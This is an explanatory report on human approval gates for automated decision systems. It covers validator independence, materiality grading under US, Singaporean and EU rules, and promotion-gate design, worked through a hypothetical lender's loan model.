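# Human approval gates and the separation of developers from validators in high-stakes AI deployment

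## The people and steps in approving an automated decision system

An automated decision system is software that takes in the facts of a case and returns a decision, or a score or recommendation that someone acts on. Banks use these systems to grant or refuse credit, hospitals to flag suspicious scans, and welfare offices to sort claims. One system may decide many thousands of cases in the same way, so a single fault can harm many people before anyone notices. Many organisations therefore have someone who did not build the system test it before it goes into use, and someone with the authority to reject it decide whether it may go live. Once it is running, other people may review its individual decisions and change the ones they think are wrong.

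### From building to live use

Suppose a lender wants a model to accept or refuse loan applications. The developer is the data team that chooses the past loans the model will learn from, picks a statistical method and sets the score an applicant needs. Developers test their own work as they go. They also have to document it, because the next person to handle the model has to understand it without having made it. *Guideline E-23*, which Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), will bring into effect in May 2027, lists designing, evaluating and documenting a model's method among the developer's duties.

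Next, the validator tests whether the model is sound and fit for its use. (OSFI calls this person the "model reviewer", which is easy to confuse with the people who later review individual loans.) The validator looks for both errors and misuse. The *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, explains that a model can do damage because it contains errors or because people use a sound model for the wrong purpose. The lender's model might misread income data. It might also work well for salaried homeowners, whose loans it was trained on, but badly for the students to whom the marketing department now wants to lend.

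The validator examines the design and the data, varies the inputs to see whether small changes greatly alter the result, and compares the model's forecasts with what borrowers did during a period whose data the developer did not use to build it, a test bankers call back-testing. The developer answers the validator's questions, but the FDIC warns banks not to treat a model's developer as an objective source, or the only source, on its quality. The validator then writes a report on what they examined, what is wrong with the model, and what its limits are.

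The approver reads that report and decides. In OSFI's scheme, the approver may be one person or a committee, often a senior one, and typically considers the validator's findings without repeating the tests. The approver can also allow use with limits. Where validation finds significant deficiencies, the FDIC expects a bank to keep the model out of use or allow it only under very tight constraints until somebody has fixed them, and to reject the model if nobody can. Our lender's committee might let the model decide on loans below a certain sum and leave larger ones to its staff. A promotion gate is the point that a system cannot pass until it has met stated conditions and an authorised person has approved it. How much work goes into the gate depends on the system's materiality, meaning how much its output matters.

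A validator answers technical questions, such as whether the model wrongly refuses one applicant in twenty or one in fifty. An approver then decides whether the lender should accept that rate, which is a business and sometimes an ethical judgment. Regulators have been flexible about dividing these roles. OSFI's *Enterprise-Wide Model Risk Management for Deposit-Taking Institutions* (2017) sometimes allowed the same people to fill both, depending on the size of the institution and the materiality of the model, provided that no conflict of interest arose and independence was maintained. OSFI is stricter about separating model development from validation, and its newer guideline repeats that the review process should be independent of development.

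After approval, the model goes live. Case reviewers, in this example loan officers, then review the model's decisions on individual applications and either let them stand or change them, though not every organisation employs such reviewers. Meanwhile, somebody monitors the model as a whole, tracking the share of applicants it refuses, the share of borrowers who default and any drift in the kind of people applying. The FDIC wants monitoring to start on the first day of real use and each model to be reviewed at least once a year.

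Monitoring also uses the case reviewers' work. If staff keep overruling a model, or if their changes consistently improve on its results, the FDIC says this is often a sign that the model needs revision. The developer then builds a new version, which goes back through validation if the change is material.

OSFI notes that the stages of a model's life do not necessarily occur in sequence. The FDIC allows for cases where a bank has to use a model before it can validate it properly, for instance because too little data exists yet. The bank should then tell users and senior management about the missing tests and add other controls to compensate.

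### One approval per version, one review per decision

The decision to put a system, or a new version of it, into use is a release approval. A person's check of one output of a system already in use is a case review. The lender's figures, all of them invented, show how far apart the two are. Its model handles 200,000 applications a year and refuses 50,000 of them. Of those refusals 4%, or 2,000, are wrong, in the sense that the lender's own policy, applied to the true facts, would have granted the loan. (Some of the 150,000 acceptances will be mistakes as well, but the example leaves them aside.)

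The approver makes one decision about a version that runs unchanged all year, while loan officers who review every refusal make 50,000, or about 200 each working day. About eight of those 200 refusals will be wrong, with nothing to distinguish them from the rest. At ten minutes a file, the reviews would keep about five people busy full time.

Each kind of check can also reveal things the other cannot. A validator with good test data can estimate that about 4% of refusals will be wrong, and may find that the errors cluster among applicants with irregular incomes, but cannot identify the people affected because they have not applied yet. A loan officer reviewing one application can see that the model mistook a monthly salary for a yearly one. The officer cannot tell from that file alone whether the mistake is isolated or has affected hundreds of other applicants.

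The approver may have known about the 4% and accepted it, perhaps because the staff who used to decide by hand were wrong more often. In that case, the 2,000 bad refusals are not a failure of the release approval, because they fall within what it allowed. Unless applicants complain, only case review will correct any of them.

Evidence about people who review individual cases does not automatically apply to people who validate the system, or the reverse. In an experiment where doctors judge scans one after another with a computer's suggestion on the screen, they work quickly through many similar cases with an answer already in view. This exposes them to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or its failure to raise an alert, even when other available evidence contradicts it. A validator may have weeks, is explicitly asked to find faults, and need not form a view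 on any single applicant. Conversely, a validation team's success in finding faulty code does not show that a loan officer will spot wrong refusals during a day of reviewing applications. The two groups may well share some weaknesses, such as deference to an impressive-looking system, but this needs to be shown in each setting.

### In, on and over the loop

The usual term for all of these roles, "human in the loop", does not distinguish between them. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute's *Humans in the loop* applies it to any process or system designed to include human oversight, intervention and collaboration, which is broad enough to cover the approver, the loan officer and the person watching the monitoring charts. "Oversight" is almost as broad. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, accepts in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025)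 that human oversight can take place before deployment as well as during operation. It concentrates on operation because an operator can still intervene at that stage before an output takes effect.

More exact definitions are available:

- A person is *in the loop* when the system cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution.
- A person is *on the loop* when the system produces decisions by default and that person can stop or change them.
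- A person is *over the loop* when that person sets the limits within which the system runs, without watching individual decisions.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. It finds that a well-known scale of automation levels does not mark the boundary between the two. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. If the human has fallen asleep, the computer therefore does nothing at level five but carries out its suggestion at level six.

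Baum and Laux define being "in the loop" by a person's position in a chain of causes, which does not guarantee the quality of their oversight. A mandatory sign-off counts as "in the loop" however routine it has become. They argue that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than someone in the loop who clicks "approve" every time.

The third term has no settled meaning. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as synonyms in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, where both describe a supervisor who can take over when something goes wrong. Baum and Laux treat setting limits in advance as a distinct kind of control, which they call anticipatory, but classify it as "on the loop". *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses "human in command" for a similar idea, referring to people who determine a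 system's high-level functioning. A separate term seems worth having, because someone who caps automatic loans in advance does a different job from someone who watches refusals as they go out, and can fail at it in different ways.

At the lender, a loan officer is in the loop if they must sign every refusal before it goes out, and on the loop if refusals go out after a day unless the officer stops them. A credit committee that sets the maximum loan and reads a monthly summary is over the loop. Some firms combine these arrangements, and others use none of them. Suade, one of the PDPC's examples, makes software that prepares banks' regulatory data. It keeps human experts in the loop for interpreting results but uses what the PDPC calls an over-the-loop approach for tuning the model. The ride-hailing company Grab makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute. It judged that no person could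 review them at that speed and that a poor allocation does little harm, so it left people out of the individual decisions and reviews the model's performance.

Terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" fit the approver awkwardly. Baum and Laux apply their terms only to systems in operation, but they also point out that the label depends on the process, and that one person can be in the loop of one process and on the loop of another. By extension, the approver is in the loop of the release, since no version goes live without the approver's consent, but not in the loop of any of the 200,000 loan decisions. A lender that advertises "a human in the loop" could mean that a person approves each release or that a person takes part in each loan decision.

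### Where the arrangement comes from

The idea that one person should not be able to complete a dangerous act alone is much older than software models. Its strictest form is the two-person rule, best known from the handling of nuclear weapons, which requires two authorised people to be present and act together. Banks use a milder version called maker-checker, or the four-eyes principle, in which one employee (the maker) enters a payment and another (the checker) must authorise it before any money moves. An employee then needs an accomplice to embezzle money this way, and the checker can catch the maker's typing errors.

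Case review resembles maker-checker more closely than model validation does, because maker-checker also works on single transactions. In case review, a machine takes the maker's place. Someone checking a payment can compare the entry with an invoice, but few checks on models have such a reference. The validator of a credit model has no list of the applicants who would have repaid, because the lender never finds out about most of those it turns away.

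Checking a model takes expertise and argument as well as a second signature. US bank supervisors centred their guidance on model risk on "effective challenge", meaning critical examination by people with the incentive, competence and influence to get a model changed. The Federal Reserve issued this guidance on 4 April 2011 as letter SR 11-7, and the FDIC has its own version. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. It keeps effective challenge, and validation before first use as the general practice, but SR 11-7 describes the separate roles in more detail.

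An organisation that pays for all these people assumes that people separate from the developer find more faults before release than the developer would find alone, and that human reviewers catch the errors the system makes in use. The lender could easily be right about the validators and wrong about the loan officers. Careful testing might have cut wrong refusals from 5,000 a year to 2,000, while the officers, with 200 files a day to get through, let nearly all of the 2,000 stand.

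## How organisations decide which systems are high-materiality

A lender with forty models cannot give each one several weeks of a validator's time, so it first grades them by materiality. The grade determines how much testing a model gets and who does it, so grading a model too low weakens every later check.

### Stakes and the chance of failure

Materiality is how much depends on a system's output, judged by what people use the output for and how much it affects. A model can be highly material and nearly always right. The loan model in the earlier example decides 200,000 applications a year and wrongly refuses 2,000 people. If its developer cut the wrong refusals to 500, the model would be more accurate, but its materiality would stay the same because it would still decide 200,000 applications a year.

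The current US definition of materiality comes from SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's name for the guidance it issued jointly with the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) in April 2026. The guidance defines materiality as a model's purpose together with its exposure. Assessing purpose means judging how important the model's task is, and the agencies generally see more risk in models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions. A bank can often measure it, for instance by the size of the loan portfolio the model affects.

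Inherent risk covers weaknesses in the model itself and is separate from materiality. It rises with the model's complexity and the number of assumptions it needs, and it also depends on input quality and gaps in the data. It is therefore closer to the chance of failure than materiality is, though nobody computes it as a probability. A bank judges overall risk by considering inherent risk in light of materiality, so shaky assumptions matter far more in a model that sets mortgage prices than in one that orders stationery.

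Singapore puts some of these things together. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, looked at how selected banks managed their AI in mid-2024 and published its findings as *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024). Most of the banks graded their systems on three factors:

- *Impact* is the effect on the bank, its customers and others, whether financial, operational, regulatory or reputational.
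- *Complexity* covers the nature of the system and also the novelty of the use to which the bank puts it.
- *Reliance* is how much autonomy the system has, and a bank may count people in the loop as reducing it.

MAS proposed the same three factors in its draft guidelines of November 2025.

### Two models under two schemes

Suppose the lender's loan model is a simple statistical formula, and the lender also has a neural network that forecasts how many people will phone its help line each day so that a manager can plan shifts.

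| | Loan model | Call forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose (US) | Controls the lender's credit risk | Plans shifts |
| Exposure (US) | 200,000 applications a year | One staff rota |
| US grade | High | Immaterial |
| Impact (Singapore) | Applicants lose loans, the lender takes on bad debts | Callers wait longer |
| Complexity (Singapore) | Low | High |
| Reliance (Singapore) | Lower if officers sign each refusal | High, since the rota follows the forecast |
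| Singapore grade | High if impact leads | Depends on the weighting |

A bank that scored each factor from 1 to 3 and added the scores would give the loan model 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 and the call forecast 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. Its validators would then prioritise the forecast, which is used for staff rotas, over the loan model, which has a greater impact. The banks in the MAS review chose their own measures, so they need not add scores this way. A bank can avoid the problem by letting impact set a minimum grade that the other two factors can only raise.

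Reliance is the more troublesome factor. If the lender has officers review every refusal, it relies less on the model, so the model's grade may fall and its validation may become lighter. This is justified only if the officers catch the errors. If they let nearly all of the 2,000 wrong refusals stand, the lender has weakened validation because of a review that hardly works. It would be safer to grade the model as if nobody reviewed its output, and to take the review into account only after measuring how many errors the officers catch. Purpose and exposure, the two US factors, raise this problem less directly because neither refers to human review.

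The US definition can also miss harm to customers, because the agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences and measure exposure by the bank's decisions. The lender sees 2,000 wrong refusals as 2,000 missed customers against 150,000 loans granted, but each one may mean a lost home or a failed business for the person refused. Singapore's impact factor explicitly includes customers. Both schemes give the loan model a high grade, but they could grade a model differently if its errors did little harm to the bank and serious harm to its customers.

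### What the grade changes

At most of the banks MAS reviewed, AI systems with a higher materiality grade needed independent validation before deployment, while others got only a peer review. A peer reviewer is typically a developer from another team in the same unit, who answers to the same managers as the system's developer. One bank had every AI system independently validated and used the grade to set the depth of validation. Systems with a higher grade could also need fuller documentation and more frequent revalidation.

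Under MAS's draft guidelines, institutions were to match a system's explainability to its assessed materiality and prepare contingency plans for high-risk AI, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management*.

In the United States, a bank need only list an immaterial model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. The FDIC and its fellow agencies want "more comprehensive and rigorous oversight" for more material models, but leave most of the details to the bank. SR 26-2 replaced the FDIC's older guidance and dropped its minimum of one review a year, so review frequency now depends on factors such as the model's purpose and how often it changes.

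### Who has to grade, and from when

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, though it may also matter to smaller banks that depend heavily on models. They state that it sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply. A bank can still face action if it manages its models so poorly that it breaks the law or engages in what US regulators call unsafe or unsound practices. But an examiner cannot object to a loan model's implausibly low grade merely because the grade departs from the guidance.

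The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies left them out because they consider both novel and fast-changing. The OCC announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, that the agencies would soon request information on how banks use such systems. Until the agencies act on that information, each bank's own governance has to determine the controls. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A lender could therefore replace its statistical model with a chatbot, or with a bare rule refusing anyone under a certain income, and either replacement would fall outside SR 26-2 even though it decided the same 200,000 applications.

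Singapore's guidelines, which MAS issued on 7 October 2026, have a much wider scope and apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI (Tan, 2026, *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector*). Proportionality gives small firms relief, since each institution should assess how to meet the expectations given the nature and scale of its AI use.

Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* says the requirements for oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and those for AI life cycle controls and institutions' capabilities on 7 October 2028. The draft put grading among the risk management systems and testing among the life cycle controls. If the final text keeps that arrangement, institutions will have to know which systems are high-materiality up to a year before they must have all the corresponding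 tests in place.

### Categories fixed by law or by government

The EU's AI Act leaves less to the organisation's judgment. An annex to the Act lists high-risk uses, including evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals. The list sets no minimum size, so it covers a lender that scores fifty people a year as well as one that scores 200,000. A provider (roughly, whoever develops a system and puts it on the market or into service) can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people, as the loan model does. The call forecast is not on the list.

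High-risk systems carry a set of duties, including human oversight. These were due to start applying in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

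A list is harder to manipulate than a score, but it can miss important systems. The AI Act's credit entry covers only individuals, so it leaves out a model that decides on loans to large companies, however much money is involved. Under the US definition, that model would probably be rated highly material on exposure alone. Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* describes Singapore's draft as generally less prescriptive than the AI Act, but still detailed enough to require major compliance work.

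Memorandum M-25-21 (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, classes AI used by US federal agencies as "high-impact" when its output serves as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, including their access to credit. The memorandum does not cover private lenders, but a government loan programme that used the same model to decide on applications would fall within the definition. The "principal basis" test is similar to Singapore's reliance factor and can be misapplied in the same way, because an official may sincerely regard the model's score as one consideration among several and still follow it nearly every time.

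### Cases that grading can miss

Suppose thirty of the lender's forty models are small, such as one that sets overdraft limits and another that times payment reminders. Each affects 5,000 customers and has a low grade, but all thirty take income figures from the same outside supplier. If the supplier starts sending yearly incomes instead of monthly ones, all thirty models go wrong at once, for up to 150,000 customers. Grading each model separately would not reveal this risk. The US agencies therefore want banks to assess risk in aggregate as well, including the risk from shared data, assumptions and methods. A bank can do so only if it records which models use which sources, and in 2024 MAS found only a few banks using their AI inventories to track such dependencies. The simplest remedy may be to grade the shared source as if it were a model, based on everything that depends on it.

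In effect, a materiality grade applies to a model in a particular use, so a low-grade model can become material without any change to its code. For example, a marketing department may have a model that predicts which customers will open an email, and the credit department may start using its scores to choose who gets a loan offer. A promotion gate that only new versions have to pass will not stop this. US regulators ask banks to consider further analysis when they extend a model beyond its original application. The banks in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* used inventories that record the purpose, jurisdiction and other conditions for which each system is approved. MAS adds that approval in one country should not automatically count in another, where the data and assumptions may differ.

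A general assistant is harder to track. Suppose the lender buys a chatbot for drafting letters, and some loan officers begin pasting in applicants' bank statements and asking whether to lend. Every system in the inventory still has the right grade for its recorded use, but the lender now has a high-materiality system in operation that no validator has tested for lending decisions. The chatbot is generative, so SR 26-2 does not cover it. Singapore's draft applied lighter expectations to AI that is not an integrated part of a business process, but a footnote suggested that institutions should treat any high-risk use as integrated. The lighter treatment should therefore end once officers use the chatbot to decide on loans. Under the EU's Act, an organisation takes on the provider's duties if it changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that the system becomes high-risk. It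 is less clear whether an informal habit among a few officers counts as such a change.

All of these rules depend on somebody knowing what the officers are doing. Banks commonly ask staff to attest to the AI they use, but this works poorly when staff don't think of a practice as a new use. Logs of what staff send to the assistant would be better evidence.

Developers who grade their own systems have an incentive to grade them low, because a low grade means less documentation and may allow a colleague to review the system instead of an independent validator. SR 26-2 does not specify who assigns the grade, although it asks for clear roles and attention to conflicts of interest. The EU's Act lets providers decide that a listed system qualifies for the exemption, provided they document the assessment. In the MAS review, the banks' model risk staff often made the final decision on whether something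 counted as AI, and it would be natural for them to make the final decision on grades too. They can check purpose and exposure without reading any code, by asking how many cases the model decides and what happens to the people concerned, but they depend more on the developer's account when judging complexity.

### Industry's objections to the rules

ASIFMA (2026), an Asian trade association of about 150 banks, asset managers and other financial firms, supported grading in principle but objected to several parts of Singapore's draft. Most of its members did not want complexity as a main factor. They argued that a simple model can seriously harm clients while a complex internal tool may do no harm, and that treating every AI agent as complex makes the factor even less useful. The rota example supports their view on grading. Complexity should still affect testing, though, because a complicated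 model takes more work to test. The US approach seems better here because it leaves complexity out of materiality but bases the rigour of testing on both. ASIFMA's own proposal, to keep complexity as a secondary factor that modifies the grade, is similar.

The association also wanted full inventory entries only for higher-risk uses and minimal entries for the rest, since complete records of every use could be a heavy burden and might discourage firms from adopting AI. That is reasonable for most inventory fields, but even a minimal entry should list data sources. Otherwise, the lender may not notice that its thirty small models rely on the same data until they fail together.

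ASIFMA also asked MAS to limit the guidelines to AI that an institution itself procures, arguing that almost every supplier will soon use AI somewhere and that a bank cannot test what runs entirely inside another company. MAS did not accept this limit on accountability. Under the final guidelines, institutions are accountable for AI used in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). Otherwise, a lender could avoid grading its loan model by buying credit decisions as a service. ASIFMA's practical complaint still has some force, because being accountable for a supplier's model does not give a bank access to it.

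MAS was more accommodating on timing and guidance. The draft allowed twelve months for everything, and ASIFMA suggested more time or a phased start for the inventory, life cycle controls and third-party management. MAS gave the life cycle controls an extra year. ASIFMA also asked for templates and checklists, and in March 2026 MAS and a consortium of 24 firms published a toolkit for managing AI risks. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) describes the toolkit as covering generative and agentic systems as well as older kinds.

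US regulators conceded more to industry. They cited industry feedback as one reason for revising the 2011 guidance, and the new version allows minimal treatment of immaterial models. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that the 2011 guidance did not require them to validate their models every year.

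## How a promotion gate is built

The lender's loan model is high-materiality, so every new version has to pass the full promotion gate before it decides on real applications. The gate is partly software, which controls what reaches the live system, and partly the people whose decisions the software waits for. Suppose version 8 is due to replace version 7. Its route might look like this:

| Step | Entry condition | Evidence required | Who may move it on | On failure |
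|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The developer has a finished version | Code, trained model, settings, data sources, intended use | Developer | The live system cannot load it |
| Automatic tests | Complete registration | Test results against fixed thresholds | Software | Back to the developer |
| Validation | No blocking test failed | Validator's report on faults and limits | Validator | Back to the developer, or advice to reject |
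| Approval | A finished report on this exact version | The report and the approver's reasons | Approver | Rejection, or approval for a narrower use |
| Limited release | A valid approval | Results on a tenth of applications, next to version 7's | Approver, or software applying criteria the approver set | Version 7 takes back all applications |
| Full release | Limited release stayed within its limits | Continuous monitoring | No further step | Return to version 7, or staff decide by hand |

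*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a similar first step in a gateway that passes a company's requests to AI models from several suppliers. A newly registered model stays "staged" and receives no requests until someone enables a deployment. If people forget a step, the model stays off, which is safer than turning it on by mistake.

A version that fails does not always have to start over. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a gate that checks signatures and records of origin and can allow, block or quarantine an item. Quarantine would suit a version whose evidence is incomplete, for instance because a test server was down overnight.

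### What software can check

Software can check whether a validation report exists and concerns the right version, whether the approver was authorized, and whether a measured error rate is below a limit. It cannot determine whether the test cases resemble future applicants or whether the limit is sensible. If the lender's policy requires validators to examine irregular incomes, the software can confirm that the report has a section on them, but a person has to read the section to judge whether it is adequate.

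*From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) sets formal conditions for moving an AI system into live use. One is that the evidence must come from the version going live. Another is that the approval must cover that version, be given by someone entitled to give it, and come after the evidence. The paper acknowledges that the timing requirement does not measure the substance of a review, so an approval given two seconds after the report arrives would satisfy it.

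A blocking check stops the version, while an advisory check attaches a warning for the validator and approver to consider. At the lender, an income field in the wrong unit should block the version. A rise in the refusal rate from 25% to 27% would mean 4,000 more refusals a year, but it might be correct if more applicants are now deep in debt. A person needs to look into it, and the lender could let the version continue only once the validator has explained the rise in writing.

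People learn to ignore warnings when there are too many. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of controls on machine-learning systems. One of these studies found that badly calibrated monitoring produces too many alarms, and that some teams respond by switching the monitoring off. Too many blocking checks hold up good versions and encourage developers to look for a way around the gate. The gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* runs new controls in shadow mode before they can block anything. The lender could similarly run a proposed check on its last twenty versions to see how many good ones the check would have stopped.

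The designers must also decide what happens when evidence is missing. If the gate checks only for recorded failures, a version can pass because the test server crashed and recorded none. A fail-closed gate treats missing evidence as a failure. Nirujan and colleagues describe one such design, which allows promotion only when the required evidence satisfies the rules at each stage.

### Tying an approval to one exact version

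The label "version 8" does not identify a system precisely enough. A developer might fix a small bug after validation and keep the label, and the approver's signature would then cover code that nobody had validated.

A cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file's contents, solves this problem. Changing even one character of the file produces a different string. The approval stores the hash of the version that the validator tested. Before a server starts using the model, it computes the hash of the files it holds, and it does not use the model if the two hashes differ.

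The hash has to cover everything that affects a decision. If the lender raises the score an applicant needs from 620 to 640, the model file stays the same but thousands of people may get a different answer. One design in the review by Nirujan and colleagues computes hashes for the data, the scripts that prepare it, the settings and the trained model, then combines them into a single hash that changes if any part does.

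A lender can compute hashes only for files it holds. If it rents a model that runs on a supplier's computers, the supplier may update the model without changing any of the lender's files. The lender can ask for a fixed version and rerun the same tests every day, but passing those tests is weaker evidence that the model is unchanged than a matching hash. Hashes also don't cover live data. When the income supplier in the earlier example switches from monthly to yearly figures, every hash still matches, so the lender also needs checks on incoming data.

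### Enforcing "the author may not approve"

A policy document can forbid developers to approve their own work, but people can break the rule by accident or under deadline pressure. Software can refuse the approval instead. The lender's rule might look like this in simplified code:

```
allow release of VERSION to SERVER only if:
    report.hash   == hash(files on SERVER)
    approval.hash == hash(files on SERVER)
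    report.person   not in VERSION.authors
    approval.person not in VERSION.authors
    approval.person has role "approver, loan models"
    approval.time > report.time
    today <= approval.expiry
    test.upper_bound <= 1%
otherwise: deny, and record which line failed
```

The list of authors should come from the logged change history. If the developer fills it in on a form, the rule fails whenever they leave out a name.

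A rule can also return obligations along with its decision, such as obtaining a person's approval or writing an audit entry. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026), from the vendor SuperAgentX AI, proposes a system with such rules.

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that controls which documents AI agents may use. In its governed mode, nobody can publish a document version they wrote, even if they have a reviewer's rights. The system enforces this rule in the interface that every program must use to change a document's status. Hiding the "approve" button would not be enough, because an author could send the request without using the screen. Governed mode is off by default, and the system approves new documents automatically until an organisation switches it on.

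GitHub, a widely used service for storing and releasing code, also leaves the choice to its customers. According to GitHub's *Actions* (2023), a required reviewer could previously start a deployment and then approve it. In October 2023, the company added an option that, as GitHub's *Deployments and environments* explains, stops whoever started a deployment from approving it. However, the person who starts a deployment may not be the person who wrote the code. A developer could therefore approve their own code by asking a colleague to start the deployment, which is why the lender's rule checks authorship. GitHub also lets an organisation name up to six reviewers but needs only one of them to approve.

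The approval does control what a job can access, though. According to GitHub's *Review deployments*, a job gains access to the live environment's secrets once someone has approved it and any other protection rules have passed. If the lender stores the password to its live servers only there, an unapproved job cannot reach them.

### Two-party review in software supply chains

SLSA is a standard for protecting software from tampering on its way from developers to users. Its document *Source* sets out four levels for source code. The first requires version control, the second requires a reliable history of changes, and the third requires technical enforcement of the organisation's own rules. The fourth requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch, which is a line of development that the organisation has chosen to guard. These can be the person who uploads the change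 and one reviewer, or two reviewers.

The approval applies to the final revision, so if the developer makes further changes during the review, someone has to review those too. It also applies to a particular context, so moving reviewed code to another branch normally requires a new review. Reviewers must be able to see clearly what accepting the change would do.

SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so two people would have to review a change uploaded by an AI coding agent, unless the organisation grants the agent a standing exception as a "trusted robot". The standard allows such exceptions for automation that no person can influence alone. Its example is a bot that updates third-party components.

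Two-party review makes it harder for a malicious or careless person to change the code alone, but it does not replace validation. The second person may be a close colleague who shares the developer's assumptions, and SLSA recommends only that reviews cover, at a minimum, the security-relevant properties of the code. A reviewer can read a changed line of code, but retraining a neural network may alter millions of numbers that a reader cannot interpret. The lender needs tests to find out how such a change affects applicants.

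### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the lender wants no more than 1% of version 8's refusals to be wrong. The validator runs the model on recent applications, picks 300 of the refusals at random and has experienced loan officers review each file. Assume the officers judge every file correctly and find no wrong refusals.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in 300 random refusals is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1% that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and it is smaller at higher error rates. Finding no errors therefore lets the lender put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the error rate.

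For other sample sizes, the upper bound is about 3/n when p is small. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to doctors who have not yet seen a particular complication, and restricted it to samples of more than 30.

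The lender refuses 50,000 people a year, so an upper bound of 1% still allows up to 500 bad refusals. A lower limit needs a larger sample:

| Tolerated error rate | Refusals to check, with no errors found | Bad refusals a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 75 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 500 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 250 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 50 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 5 |

At ten minutes a file, the last test would occupy about three people for a year. Finding errors also increases the number of files the lender needs to keep the upper bound at 1%, to about 475 for one wrong refusal and about 630 for two.

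Requiring zero errors in 300 files would often reject good models. A version with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass only about 22% of the time. The lender could reduce this problem by using a larger sample and allowing a small number of errors, with both numbers fixed in advance.

Repeated attempts make the gate easier to pass by chance. A version with a true error rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing once, but ten attempts with fresh samples give it about a 40% chance of passing at least once. Reusing the same 300 files is worse, because the developer can fix those cases and leave similar ones broken. The gate should therefore record every attempt, and the validator should keep the test files away from the developer.

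The calculation also depends on the files being a random sample of the people the model will affect. If 30 of the 300 files belong to applicants with irregular incomes, finding no errors among them gives an upper bound of about 9.5% on the error rate for that group. If the group accounts for 5,000 refusals a year, up to 475 could be wrong.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% upper bounds to be cautious can backfire when people feed them into later calculations. Suppose the lender tests one model on 300 files and another on 3,000, and neither makes an error. The upper bounds on their error rates are 1% and 0.1%. These bounds differ only because the lender tested the second model on more files, so they don't forecast the models' error rates or show that the second model is more accurate.

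### Releasing to a small share of cases

In a limited release, which engineers call a canary release, version 8 decides a randomly chosen share of real applications and version 7 decides the rest. With a 10% share, version 8 would refuse about 20 people a day and reach 300 refusals in 15 working days. If 4% of its refusals were wrong, it would have harmed 12 people by then, compared with 120 in a full release. With a 1% share, it would take 150 working days to reach 300 refusals, so a lender that releases very cautiously might learn little for months.

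Problems such as crashes or missing data show up at once, but officers still have to check the files to find wrong refusals, and bad loans may take years to default. For models that forecast far ahead, the FDIC's version of the 2011 guidance recommended "early warning" measures that start soon after the model is introduced, alongside later back-testing. It also recommended testing the forecasts of both the original and the adjusted model against real outcomes.

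*AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) proposes an automatic stop if the new version's error rate is more than 2% above the old one's. A gate needs a more exact rule, because 2% could mean a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. If version 7 gets 4% of refusals wrong, a relative increase of 2% would bring the rate to 4.08%, or 40 more wrong refusals a year, while an increase of two percentage points would bring it to 6%, or 1,000 more.

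The same design lets an AI agent make release decisions when its confidence is at least 0.8 and sends less confident decisions to a person. That may be reasonable for the help-line forecast, but it would be risky for the loan model, because a wrong decision made with high confidence would never reach the approver.

### Conditions, expiry and re-approval

An approver might accept version 8 only for loans under $10,000 and only until the end of June. Both conditions can be settings in the live system, so that it sends larger loans to staff automatically. A condition such as "take particular care with students" is much weaker because it depends on busy officers remembering it.

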